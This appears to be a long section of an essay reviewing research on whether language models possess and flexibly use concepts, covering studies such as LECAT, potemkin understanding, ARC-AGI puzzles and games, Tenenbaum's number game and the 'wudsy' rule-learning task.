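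The 3 percent may partly reflect how the test was worded. The irrelevant details were single adjectives, while most of the contexts meant to strengthen or weaken the feature were longer phrases, such as "with no money" and "with a lot of money". All the models, including the one trained only on repetition, made "poor" or "fast" less likely after the weakening phrases than after the adjectives at least 86 percent of the time. A model that had learned nothing about money but assigned "poor" a lower probability after any long phrase would produce the same result and also fail the strengthening test. Comparing "no money" directly with "a lot of money" would separate the effect of meaning from that of phrase length, but LECAT's four comparisons don't include this one.

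The evidence from the larger models' training data supports the same conclusion, but only weakly. Models tended to do worse on features that the data mostly stated plainly, such as blueberries being rich in antioxidants, though this correlation was not significant for any single model. The share of text giving a context in which the feature clearly applies had a significant positive correlation with results only for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, at 0.16.

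### Would an assistant fail too?

LECAT measures how likely a base model is to write "fast" next, which is different from asking it whether something is fast. Mun and colleagues checked their measure by having another model judge passages that the base models wrote freely, and the judgments correlated with the measure at 0.88. This makes it less likely that the results depend on counting single tokens, but it is not evidence about assistants like ChatGPT. A user can ask an assistant directly whether an airplane with broken engines is fast, and the assistant can reason about the engines before it answers.

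Assistants could still have trouble with generics such as "Airplanes are fast", which are generalisations that allow exceptions. Someone who hears that birds fly and that Tweety is a bird can conclude that Tweety flies, but should drop the conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most of the models tested either treated generics as if they had no exceptions or failed to distinguish this kind of reasoning from strict deduction. Those models are now more than a year old, and a model that reasons badly about generics may still be right that penguins don't fly.

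### The letter and the spirit of a rule

Assistants do much better when they judge a particular case. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, asked people and models whether someone had broken a rule. In one story, a rule bans shoes in an apartment to keep the floor clean. Visitors in dirty boots break both the letter and the spirit of the rule. Someone in brand-new shoes breaks only the letter, and someone barefoot with filthy feet breaks only the spirit.

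Previous studies had found that people consider both the letter and the spirit of a rule, and that models give similar answers. But the stories were online, so the models could have learned the answers from the studies. Nunes and colleagues therefore wrote new versions after the models' training cutoffs. For example, they replaced a blind man's guide dog with a service dog, and a badly behaved pet monkey with a squawking parrot. They gave the old or new stories to 115 people and to GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2. All four models responded to both the letter and the spirit of the rule in the new stories, as people did.

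Nunes and colleagues had predicted that the old and new stories would produce the same results. Instead, people gave slightly less weight to the letter of the rule in the new stories, and so did every model. The researchers take this as evidence that the models picked up on a subtle difference that they had missed. Memorisation does not easily explain this result, though the difference between people's responses to the old and new stories was tiny and only just significant.

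A second experiment used newer and smaller models, varied the instructions and reversed the rating scale. The models' average ratings still correlated closely with people's, with a median of 0.91. Another pair of experiments tested a context that should make no difference to a model. People rely more on a rule's purpose when they have to answer within four seconds, and more on its wording when they have to wait for 15. Mentioning these time limits to a model doesn't change how long it has to process the question. The limits had no effect on GPT-4o and Llama 3.2. Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash shifted in the same direction as people, which may be a sign of memorisation, and the other four models shifted in ways that matched people only partly or went in the opposite direction. These shifts depended much more on the wording of the instructions than the effects of letter and spirit did.

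The last experiment is the most relevant to assistants that reason at length. Nunes and colleagues set five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, to low, medium or high reasoning effort. All five took both the letter and the spirit into account at every level. Extra effort made no detectable difference to three of them. Claude Sonnet 5 gave somewhat less weight to the letter as effort increased, and the open model GPT-OSS-120B was most likely to find a violation at low effort. This experiment used the published stories, so memorisation is harder to rule out. But if assistants also turn out to distinguish broken airplanes from red ones well, long reasoning may not be the main cause. Further training, greater size or being asked directly could also explain it.

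A direct question or a story that includes the rule's purpose makes the task easier. In LECAT, the model isn't told that the state of the engines matters.

The rule experiments also show that a judgement can change with context while the concept stays the same. A guide dog is as much a dog as an unruly pet, and the restaurant's sign forbids both. People and models that excuse the guide dog need to understand why the restaurant put up the sign, but they don't need a different concept of dogs.

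## Whether models can use a concept in a new task

Someone who has learned a town's streets by walking to work can use that knowledge to direct a stranger to the station. Concepts should carry over to new tasks in this way, but a language model could have a representation that helps it with one task and has no effect on any other. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, call a representation deployable in a given context if it helps cause the model's response there, and inert in that context if it doesn't, even if a probe can read it. A representation is flexibly deployable if the model can also use it in contexts other than the one that produced it.

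Editing Othello-GPT's representation of the board changes the moves it predicts, so the network does use that representation. But it only predicts moves, so we can't tell whether it could use the representation for anything else. With a language model, it is hard to think of a new use of the word "dog" to test, because the model has already read about so many. Researchers can avoid this problem by teaching the model something that was not in its training text and then giving it a different task that requires what it learned.

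### Learning a map from a walk

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), placed common words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on a grid. A program then moved at random between neighbouring words, and Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, received only the list of words visited. To continue the list correctly, the model had to name a neighbour of the last word.

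Once the list was long enough, the model's hidden states for the words formed a grid too. In another version the words lay on a ring, with "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides. The hidden states for these two words were close together in an early layer, presumably because both are fruit, but almost opposite each other by layer 26. Park and colleagues took the idea from conceptual role semantics, and the words had acquired a new role.

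To measure how well the hidden states match the layout, both teams used a quantity called Dirichlet energy. In Lepori's version it is

$$E = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{\sum_{i,j} \lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}$$

Here h_i is the average hidden state for word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. E is low when neighbours have similar hidden states. Suppose "apple", "sand" and "math" lie in a line in that order. If their hidden states are 0, 1 and 2, E is (1 + 1)/6, or 0.33. If they are 0, 2 and 1, E is (4 + 1)/6, or 0.83.

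In Park's experiments, the energy reached its lowest point shortly before the model's accuracy began to climb steeply. A model could also do well by finding an earlier occurrence of the last word and copying the word that came after it. The chance that a given word has already appeared among l words drawn at random from n is 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l. With 25 words, this chance reaches 87 percent after 50 draws. The model's accuracy didn't follow this curve.

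The words' old meanings were harder to override when the words already had a familiar order. When the days of the week were arranged on a ring in scrambled order, the usual order still dominated the model's hidden states, and the new order appeared only in less prominent directions. Even so, the model learned to follow the new order.

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) mixed walks over two layouts to test whether a model uses such a map. Copying late-layer hidden states from one run into another transferred almost all of the model's preference for one layout. Adding a vector for a layout also shifted the predictions in the intended direction, whereas control vectors did not. They conclude that the model infers the structure and copies recent steps at the same time. So the model can use the map, at least in the task that produced it.

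### Using the map for something else

Lepori and colleagues repeated the experiment with four open models (OLMo-2-13B and three sizes of Gemma 3), using grids and lines of 16 and 25 words. Again the hidden states came to match the layout. They then tested two slightly different versions of the task. In one, the walk formed the beginning of the model's own reply, and the model continued it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to give the next word in its answer. The models reliably named a neighbour in the first version but struggled in the second, although their hidden states matched the layout about equally well in both.

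The main test, adaptive world modelling, is more demanding. After the walk, the model sees pairs of words that follow a rule, such as "move two squares down", and must complete a new pair. If "wing" is two squares below "city", the answer to "city" is "wing". The walk never goes directly from one to the other, so the model has to use the layout. The researchers usually gave ten example pairs, and they tried 1,000 arrangements of the words in each condition.

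All four models did poorly. Their best results were about 40 percent, on the 16-word grid, for one-step and two-step rules. A model that ignored the rule and named any neighbour it had seen in the walk would get a one-step rule right 33 percent of the time on that grid, 31 percent on the larger one, and 52 to 53 percent on the lines. Naming a neighbour never works for the two-step rule, but a model could still get 33 percent on the small grid by picking a word that had not appeared in a pair. Only eight pairs on that grid fit the rule, and the prompt showed six of them, which leaves three such words besides the one in the question.

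The models might have failed because they couldn't work out the rule from the examples. To check this, Lepori and colleagues gave them the grid coordinates of each word. Accuracy rose substantially, and some models passed 75 percent on the small grid, so the rule was not the main obstacle for them. The researchers also found that the hidden states of the same words matched the grid less well in the example pairs than during the walk. Longer walks didn't help, and neither did showing the model three complete rounds of the task first.

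This result is compatible with the view that concepts are vectors. On that view, knowledge carries over when two tasks use the same vector, and here the vector had partly lost its new position by the time the model needed it. The design of transformers may partly explain why the model failed to use the map. What the model computes for an earlier word in one layer is available to later words only in higher layers, so if the map forms late, few layers remain in which to use it. Lepori and colleagues suggest that making the new meanings available to earlier layers might help, but they did not test this. They also did not edit any hidden states, so their evidence that the map is inert comes from the models' mistakes and from the map's fading in the examples.

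### The same task for reasoning models

Models that write out their reasoning before answering have a way around this limit, because the text they write is fed back in at the first layer. Lepori and colleagues gave the task to GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with walks of 1,500 steps. Several did much better than the open models on lines, but accuracy collapsed on grids.

The two Gemini models made almost no mistakes when the prompt described the grid, so they too could work out the rule. They were worse at discovering the grid themselves. When the researchers asked what structure lay behind a walk, the models usually, but not always, mentioned a grid of the right size. The test was lenient, since an answer counted even if it put every word in the wrong place. The models' scores on the main task improved, but were still not perfect, when they were told the size of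 the grid and that the rule concerned positions.

Limiting written reasoning had mixed effects. Gemini 2.5 Pro generally got worse when it could write only 128 tokens of reasoning, but Flash sometimes got much better when it wrote none. Lepori and colleagues speculate that Flash then had to rely on its hidden states, which held a better map than its written reasoning did. If so, Flash was able to use that map in the cases where it improved.

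These models are from 2025, and a model that can keep track of a much longer chain of reasoning might simply write the grid down. The result for the open models is more informative about concepts in hidden states, because the researchers could see that the map was present and the models still failed.

### Defining a haiku and writing one

The words on Lepori's grid had meanings that lasted for one prompt. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar gap with established concepts, such as haiku, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, writes lines that don't rhyme, and then correctly says they don't.

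Their argument starts from exams. A teacher can test whether a student understands haiku with a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A student who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Let f be someone's interpretation of a concept, f* the correct one, and F_h the set of interpretations that people actually have. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if it is a smallest set for which

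$$f \in F_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for every } x \in S \;\Longrightarrow\; f = f^*$$

This may not hold for a model, because its interpretation may lie outside F_h. A model that answers the keystone questions correctly but has the wrong interpretation has "potemkin understanding", named after the sham Potemkin villages.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2 percent of their definitions were correct. The potemkin rate is the share of further questions that a model gets wrong about a concept it has defined correctly. This rate was 0.40 both for generating examples that met certain conditions and for editing examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. The models misjudged whether something was an example about 28 percent of the time.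 The paper reports this as 0.55 because it doubles the rate for this task so that 1 means guessing.

The researchers also asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked in a separate conversation whether it was an example of the concept. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61. But o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which both reason at length, scored 0.03 and 0.04. The cause of GPT-4o's inconsistency is evidently not common to all language models.

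The study lacks a comparison with people taking the same tests. The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* complains about this, though its author expects that people would do better and counts the result as some evidence that models generalise badly. Mancoridis and colleagues reply only that the models made mistakes no one who understood the concept would make, and give examples. Some tasks are also hard for reasons other than failing to understand the concept. The psychology questions used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and experts had to label them. A model also reads tokens, not sounds, so it could know what a rhyme is and still be bad at detecting one.

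A correct definition is also weak evidence of understanding in a system that has read thousands of definitions. When Mancoridis and colleagues required correct judgements about examples as well, success on ten further examples became only modestly more likely. A memorised definition can't explain that result, so it is better evidence of a real problem than the gap between defining a concept and using it.

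### Coloured grids and the intended rule

Definitions cause less trouble when the concept is a rule the model has to discover. In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) thought the original puzzles might be too hard to be useful. They made easier ones about 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", and presented each concept in many different forms.

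A model can give the right answer without using the intended concept. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, therefore asked models to state the rule they had used. In one puzzle, the top and bottom objects disappear, and Claude Sonnet 4 stated that rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule happened to fit the examples, but the colour numbers were arbitrary, so renumbering the colours would break it.

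When the grids were written as numbers, o3 solved 77 percent of the 480 test items, Gemini 66 percent and Claude 60 percent. People, who saw the grids as pictures, solved 73 percent. In a version where models could also run code, about 27 percent of o3's and Gemini's correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 19 percent of Claude's and 7 percent of people's. The human figure is uncertain because the researchers couldn't classify another 19 percent of people's rules. Even if all of those were unintended, which is unlikely, people's share would be about the same as o3's.

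The pattern reversed when the models were given images. With code, o3 solved only 29 percent of the items but stated the intended rule for 40 percent, and for Gemini the figures were 6 and 24 percent. These models often recognised the concept but failed to draw the grid. Accuracy therefore understated their grasp of the concepts with images and overstated it in the other format.

Nobody has tested whether people given rows of numbers would also use numerical shortcuts. Beger and colleagues accept this, but they argue against inferring human-like abstraction from a high score, and the shortcuts do undermine that inference.

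### One rule in five uses

The potemkin test has since reached newer models in the form of grid puzzles. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, gave five models from 2026 the 400 training puzzles from ARC and asked for more than the usual answer. For each puzzle, the model had to:

- write a program that carries out the rule;
- judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it;
- invent a new pair;
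- repair a faulty pair;
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting one.

Claude Opus 4.6 solved 88 percent of the puzzles in the standard way but passed all five tests on 38 percent. Kimi K2.5 solved 63 percent in the standard way and passed all five tests on 39 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the five tests, passing all of them on 58 percent of the puzzles. On 50 new puzzles that no model could have seen, every model's score fell to between 1 and 8 percent.

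Much of the drop is arithmetic, since someone who passes each of five unrelated tests 90 percent of the time will pass all five only 59 percent of the time. A better comparison used 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had already passed every test once. The model failed at least one of five different tests in 25.5 percent of trials, and at least one of five repeats of the same test in 20.2 percent. New uses were therefore harder than old ones, but most of the failures would have appeared if the researchers had just repeated the same test. The failures look more like unreliability than like a concept confined to one task.

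Beger and colleagues also report that models contradict their own rules. When a model's program was correct but its answer on another test was wrong, the two agreed only 21 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a wrong answer will nearly always disagree with a correct program. The models ran mostly at low reasoning effort, and people did not take the five tests. For the new puzzles, the researchers checked only that at least one colleague could produce the right grid.

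Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, found that performance was similarly uneven within a single kind of use. They generated 1,600 new puzzles on the ConceptARC themes, each with ten test grids, and tested open models on them. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 percent of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93 percent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23 percent. It did well on finding the centre (83 percent) and badly on counting (33 percent) and "same and different" (36 percent).

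The model's hidden states grouped the puzzles mainly by what happens to the objects, such as whether they move, vanish or change colour. In one middle layer, two puzzles with the same operation were closer together than two with different operations 73 percent of the time, where chance is 50. For the 16 concepts, the figure was 64.5 percent. Matching the puzzles for appearance hardly changed the result for operations. So the hidden states capture something general across very different puzzles, but Mondorf and colleagues have not shown that the model uses it when it answers, and the grouping could be what Lepori calls inert.

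### The ARC-AGI tests in late 2026

The best models now solve nearly all of Chollet's puzzles. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the tests, has renamed the original set ARC-AGI-1 and added two more. ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles of the same kind. ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of small games with no instructions, where the player must discover the rules and the goal by acting. The table shows some of the scores ARC Prize had published by 20 November 2026.

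| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.6 (July) | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |

Scores on the games rose very quickly. Earlier in the year, GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43 percent and Claude Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The lower rows of the table show that skill at the puzzles doesn't guarantee skill at the games. Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored almost the same on the two puzzle sets but 70 points apart on the games.

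*ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report, warns that the ARC-AGI-2 tasks used to score commercial models may have leaked, because the companies' systems have already received them. ARC Prize keeps a separate set entirely private for a competition between programs that run offline. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winner scored 91.25 percent in December 2026, up from 24.03 percent a year earlier. Leaked answers can't explain that result, but these programs were built for the contest and are not general assistants.

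ARC-AGI-3 is the closest of the three to Lepori's task, since a player has to learn how an unfamiliar world works and then use that knowledge to plan. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 percent of levels. It learned the rules from less experience than most people need, which a brute-force search could not do. However, the games are small closed worlds with fixed rules, and ARC Prize does not regard a perfect score as proof of general intelligence.

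### Hidden competence and human failure

GPT-6 Astra's score also depended on how ARC Prize ran the test. The model reached at most 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9 percent when it could also keep its earlier reasoning. OpenAI had complained about the same thing in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). On one game where no leading model had got past the first level, GPT-5.6 solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

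So a model can have an ability that a test conceals, and the low scores in this area may understate what models can do. Letting a model keep its own reasoning adds nothing that it hadn't already worked out. But describing Lepori's grid in the prompt does part of the task for the model, so success with the description doesn't show that the model could have used a map it had formed itself.

Another reply is that people also fail to transfer what they know. A student who can define the sunk cost fallacy may still sit through a bad film because the ticket was expensive. Most of these studies don't compare the models with people, and the comparison matters most for Lepori's. Park and colleagues mention that people who saw a sequence of pictures based on a similar hidden layout gave very similar results to the models, but this concerns how people represent the layout, not whether they could apply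 a new rule to it. Someone who had to read 1,500 words of a random walk without paper might well do worse than GPT-5. On the ConceptARC puzzles, which people were also tested on, they relied on the intended concept more often than the models did, but they still got over a quarter of the answers wrong.

### Does written reasoning count?

While playing, GPT-6 Astra wrote notes in its own shorthand. For example, "Extend8 to3; retract10 to2" was a plan for moving two coloured mechanisms. The model uses notes like these to record what it has learned about the game and to decide what to do next. The notes are deployable by Lepori's definition because they help cause the response. Lepori and colleagues describe written reasoning as another possible way for models to represent and use new meanings.

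A model can have a concept even if it relies on written notes to use it, though one could object that the concept is then on the page and not in the model. A person who works out a seating plan on paper still has the concept of a seating plan, and the marks would be useless to anyone who couldn't interpret them. Similarly, to use the shorthand, the model has to know what "retract" means, and that knowledge comes from its weights and hidden states. The notes mostly serve as working memory, which is where concepts are combined in Shea's account.

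Long reasoning may also matter less than it seems to. With its reasoning setting at "none", GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7 percent in the set-up that preserved its earlier work, although it may have written some notes. The open models in Lepori's study had the hidden map but couldn't use it when the task changed slightly. Only GPT-6's developer can check whether the same is true of GPT-6, because outside researchers can't see its hidden states.

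## Learning a new concept from a few examples

Lepori and colleagues gave reasoning models walks of 1,500 steps on an underlying grid, and the models still often failed to apply a new rule to that grid. People can learn some concepts from far less data. Someone who hears that a computer program accepts the numbers 16, 8, 2 and 64 will usually guess that it accepts powers of two, including 4 and 32 but not 10, although "even numbers" also fits all four examples. A theory of learning from few examples has to explain why people settle on the narrower concept so quickly, and researchers can then check whether language models do the same.

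### The number game

Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, told eight people that a program accepted some of the numbers up to 100, and showed them one or four of those numbers. They then rated how likely the program was to accept each of 30 other numbers. After seeing only 16, people gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, though they rated 8 a little higher than 9, and 17 a little higher than 87. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they gave nearly all numbers ratings close to 1 for powers of two and close to 0 for the rest. The examples 16, 23, 19 and 20 fit no simple rule, and the ratings fell gradually for numbers further from them.

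The ratings look as if people sometimes apply rules and sometimes judge by resemblance, but Tenenbaum argued that a single Bayesian calculation produces both patterns. The learner begins with a stock of candidate concepts, each with a prior probability. Tenenbaum's model has 33 mathematical ones, such as odd numbers and multiples of ten, and every interval of consecutive numbers from 1 to 100. The learner assumes that the examples are a random sample from the true concept. If a concept h has |h| members, the probability of a particular set X of n examples is then

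$$P(X \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^n \text{ if every example belongs to } h, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

This formula is the size principle. It favours small concepts, and more strongly with every example. There are six powers of two from 2 to 64 and 50 even numbers, the figures in a worked example by the Gureckis Lab. A program that accepts powers of two therefore produces 16 with probability 1/6, and one that accepts even numbers does so with probability 1/50. The two ratios are

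$$\frac{1/6}{1/50} \approx 8.3 \text{ for } 16 \text{ alone} \qquad \left(\frac{1/6}{1/50}\right)^4 \approx 4{,}800 \text{ for } 16, 8, 2 \text{ and } 64$$

These ratios leave out the priors. If the learner had initially thought "even numbers" ten times as probable as "powers of two", "even numbers" would still be slightly more probable after one example, but after four, "powers of two" would be about 480 times as probable. Four even numbers drawn at random would all be powers of two only about once in 4,800 draws, which psychologists call a suspicious coincidence.

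The learner doesn't have to choose one concept. The probability that a new number y belongs is the total probability of all the concepts that contain it:

$$P(y \in C \mid X) = \sum_{h \,\ni\, y} P(h \mid X)$$

When the learner has seen only 16, many small concepts are still plausible. The interval from 14 to 19 has six members, the same number as "powers of two", so 16 supports both concepts equally, and 17 and 8 both get some support as further members. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, "powers of two" has almost all the probability, and the learner seems to follow a rule. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, the probability is spread over dozens of overlapping intervals, so a number's chance of belonging to the concept falls gradually with its distance from the examples.

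The full model accounted for 91 percent of the variation in people's ratings. It accounted for 74 percent without the size principle, and 47 percent when it used only the smallest concept that fit instead of averaging. The size principle depends on the assumption of random sampling. If people had picked the four numbers themselves and the program had only confirmed that they fit the concept, a run of powers of two would reflect people's choices and give no evidence about the size of the concept.

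### Dalmatians, dogs and animals

The same reasoning should apply to words. Someone who sees one dalmatian called a "fep" might use the word for other dogs, but three dalmatians suggest that it means only dalmatians. Molly Lewis and Michael Frank tested this in 12 online experiments published in 2018. They found a large effect, but it depended on the order of the trials. The effect was absent when people saw the three examples before the single one, and it reversed if the objects also appeared one at a time. So people don't follow the size principle as reliably as the original experiments suggested.

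In *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning*, Vera (2026) reanalysed the answers of the 520 adults who took part. Vera measured how far each test picture was from the examples in ten visual representations, including eight trained vision networks. Distance in each of the eight networks predicted part of people's behaviour, as did distance in an untrained network. But distance didn't capture the effect of which examples people saw. After three examples of one narrow kind, such as three dalmatians, people extended the word to only 1.1 percent of the other kinds of animal or object in the same broad category. After three examples from across the category, they extended it to 77.5 percent, though the average distances differed only modestly.

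The size principle isn't needed to explain this contrast, because three different animals rule out "dalmatian" altogether. But the contrast does suggest that people consider which concept would cover all the examples, not only how much a new object resembles them.

### o1-mini and the single example

*Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) used the number game to test language models. The human answers came from a public dataset by Bigelow and Piantadosi (2016), with 255 sets of one to four examples. Bazigaran and Sohn gave the same sets to o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. The model answered yes or no for every number from 1 to 100, and they averaged its answers over ten runs.

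They then compared people and o1-mini with several versions of the Bayesian learner. The table gives the average divergence between the two patterns of answers in each comparison, from 0 (identical) to 1 (the maximum).

| Version of the Bayesian learner | People | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, standard settings | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Full model, best-fitting settings | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Without the size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
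| Uses only the most probable concept | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Uses only the concept with the highest likelihood, ignoring priors | 0.66 | 0.42 |

With four examples, o1-mini was about as close to the standard Bayesian model as people were. With one example, it mostly failed to generalise. People who saw 15 often accepted nearby numbers and other multiples of five, whereas o1-mini tended to accept only 15. The candidate concepts include intervals with a single member, so "15 and nothing else" has the highest likelihood after 15, which is why the last row fits o1-mini best. Bazigaran and Sohn suggest that o1-mini may not consider several hypotheses at once.

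The form of the question may explain part of the gap. Suppose a sensible learner who has seen only the example 15 thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the program accepts 20. If asked for a yes or no, this learner should say no every time. In a dozen people with different hunches, a few would say yes, and the average would look like a graded belief even if no one had weighed several concepts. Ten runs of one model may not vary as much as a group of people does. A fairer test would ask the model for a probability, as Tenenbaum asked people.

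The table also shows that, surprisingly, removing the size principle hardly worsened the fit to people's answers, while removing the averaging nearly doubled the divergence. One likely reason is that many of the sets contain a single example, and Tenenbaum's model also did well on such sets without the size principle. Single-example sets are therefore a poor test of whether a language model uses the size principle.

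### Prompting for hypotheses

*On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) tested the size principle more directly, with 146 of the same number sets and 181 sets of cities. Austin, Dallas and Houston are all American cities, but the three together suggest the smaller concept of cities in Texas. If a model is sensitive to this coincidence, its answers should fit the smallest concept better as it sees more examples.

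When given only the question, none of the five models, which included GPT-4o and three small open ones, showed strong signs of this. The researchers then added facts about each number to the prompt, such as that 64 is even, a perfect square and a power of 2. With these facts, the effect appeared, and GPT-4o's answers in the number game matched people's almost perfectly. The researchers also tested the models' knowledge of such facts separately, and it did not explain the earlier failure. The models apparently had information about what the numbers had in common but didn't use it until it was in the prompt, much as models had more information about the feelings that go with abstract words than they listed unprompted.

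However, the added facts made the task easier, because they cover only the properties that the researchers had in mind. A model can therefore succeed by looking for the most specific property that recurs in the list. The bare question also does less to explain why o1-mini generalised so little, since o1-mini can write out hypotheses before it answers. Bazigaran and Sohn found that plain models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 generalised even less.

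All of these models were first released in 2024 or earlier, and more recent ones are much better at discovering rules. GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer moves than most people need, so a current model is unlikely to do so badly with small samples in general. But greater skill would not necessarily make its guesses from a single number more like people's, because one example doesn't determine a correct answer. If a program accepts 15, the judgment about whether it also accepts 20 depends on what sorts of concept people tend to have in mind.

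### Learning what "wudsy" means

Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, reached a much more favourable conclusion with a different task, taken from a 2016 experiment by Steven Piantadosi, Joshua Tenenbaum and Noah Goodman. People in that experiment learned the made-up word "wudsy". They saw one to five objects at a time, chose the ones they thought were wudsy, and then found out which ones were. The objects came in three sizes, three colours and three shapes.

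Of the 112 rules, 34 depended only on the object itself, as in "blue" or "blue or small, but not both". The other 78 also depended on the rest of the group, as in "same shape as a yellow object" or "the only medium-sized object". Each rule came with 25 groups, or about 75 objects. Loo and colleagues turned the pictures into descriptions such as "medium blue rectangle" and asked models to find the secret rule.

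The first experiment measured the accuracy of ten models. The table shows how often people and some of the best models were right on the last quarter of the objects.

| | Rules about the object alone | Rules about the group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma-7B | 96.9% | 78.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 95.3% | 75.4% |

The middle column is less impressive than it looks. Three sizes, three colours and three shapes make only 27 kinds of object. If each kind is equally common, about nine in ten of the objects in the last quarter will be of a kind already seen with its label. A learner that remembered those labels and guessed the rest would get about 95 percent right without any rule. Remembering labels doesn't work for rules about the group, since the same blue circle can be wudsy in one group and not in another.

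In the second experiment, GPT-4 had to state its rule before labelling each new group. For rules about single objects, its labels matched its stated rule 96.3 percent of the time, which suggests it was using that rule. But after the last group, its rule was equivalent to the correct one in only 44 percent of these cases. A Bayesian model based on the probabilistic language of thought, which searches for short programs that fit the examples, found an equivalent rule in 82 percent.

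GPT-4's rules were also longer. For "small and blue" it gave, in effect, a small blue circle, rectangle or triangle, which is correct but roundabout. For "same colour as another object" it ended up with large circles, medium triangles, and small circles that are not green. It seemed to join descriptions of the objects that had been wudsy. After the last group, GPT-4 had not found the correct rule or an equivalent for any of the group rules, while the Bayesian model had done so for 23 percent of them.

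In the third experiment, Loo and colleagues trained Gemma-7B further on people's answers, adjusting about 2 percent of its weights. They considered this fair because the Bayesian model's settings had also come from human data. On new lists of objects, the tuned model accounted for 84.8 percent of the variation in people's answers, significantly more than the Bayesian model did. It often made mistakes on the same objects as people and recovered at the same point. The Bayesian model learned more of the rules, including some that most people failed to learn, but its progress through the lists often differed from people's. Being good at the task was not enough to make a model resemble people. A version of Gemma trained on the correct labels was right 92.7 percent of the time but accounted for only 57.6 percent of the variation.

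To test whether the tuned model had just learned a separate trick for each rule, the researchers left 20 rules out of the training in the fourth experiment. The model matched people on these rules just as well as when it had trained on them. But the training made almost no difference on two rules about which colour was in the majority or minority, a notion that none of the 112 rules used. Loo and colleagues think the tuning probably made the model give more weight to logical notions it already had.

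### Does the model just implement a language of thought?

Fodor and Pylyshyn expected any successful network to be an implementation of a symbol system. Loo and colleagues doubt that language models implement the symbol system in the Bayesian model. A network that did should learn as the Bayesian model does and produce similar rules. But the tuned model matched people's learning more closely than the Bayesian model did, and GPT-4 preferred long strings of "and", "or" and "not" to short rules about the group. The researchers can't tell what causes the difference. The language models might have slightly different basic notions, such as an "or" that doesn't quite match the logician's, or they might search for rules differently.

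This argument combines evidence from two models, GPT-4, which stated the rules, and Gemma-7B, which matched people after tuning. Nobody knows whether the model that learns like people also has the unusual rules. Moreover, a network with different basic symbols would still have a language of thought. Loo and colleagues say that if having logical concepts is part of what it takes to have a language of thought, some language models qualify. Their results therefore count against a particular Bayesian theory of how people learn rules, and much less against the broader language-of-thought hypothesis.

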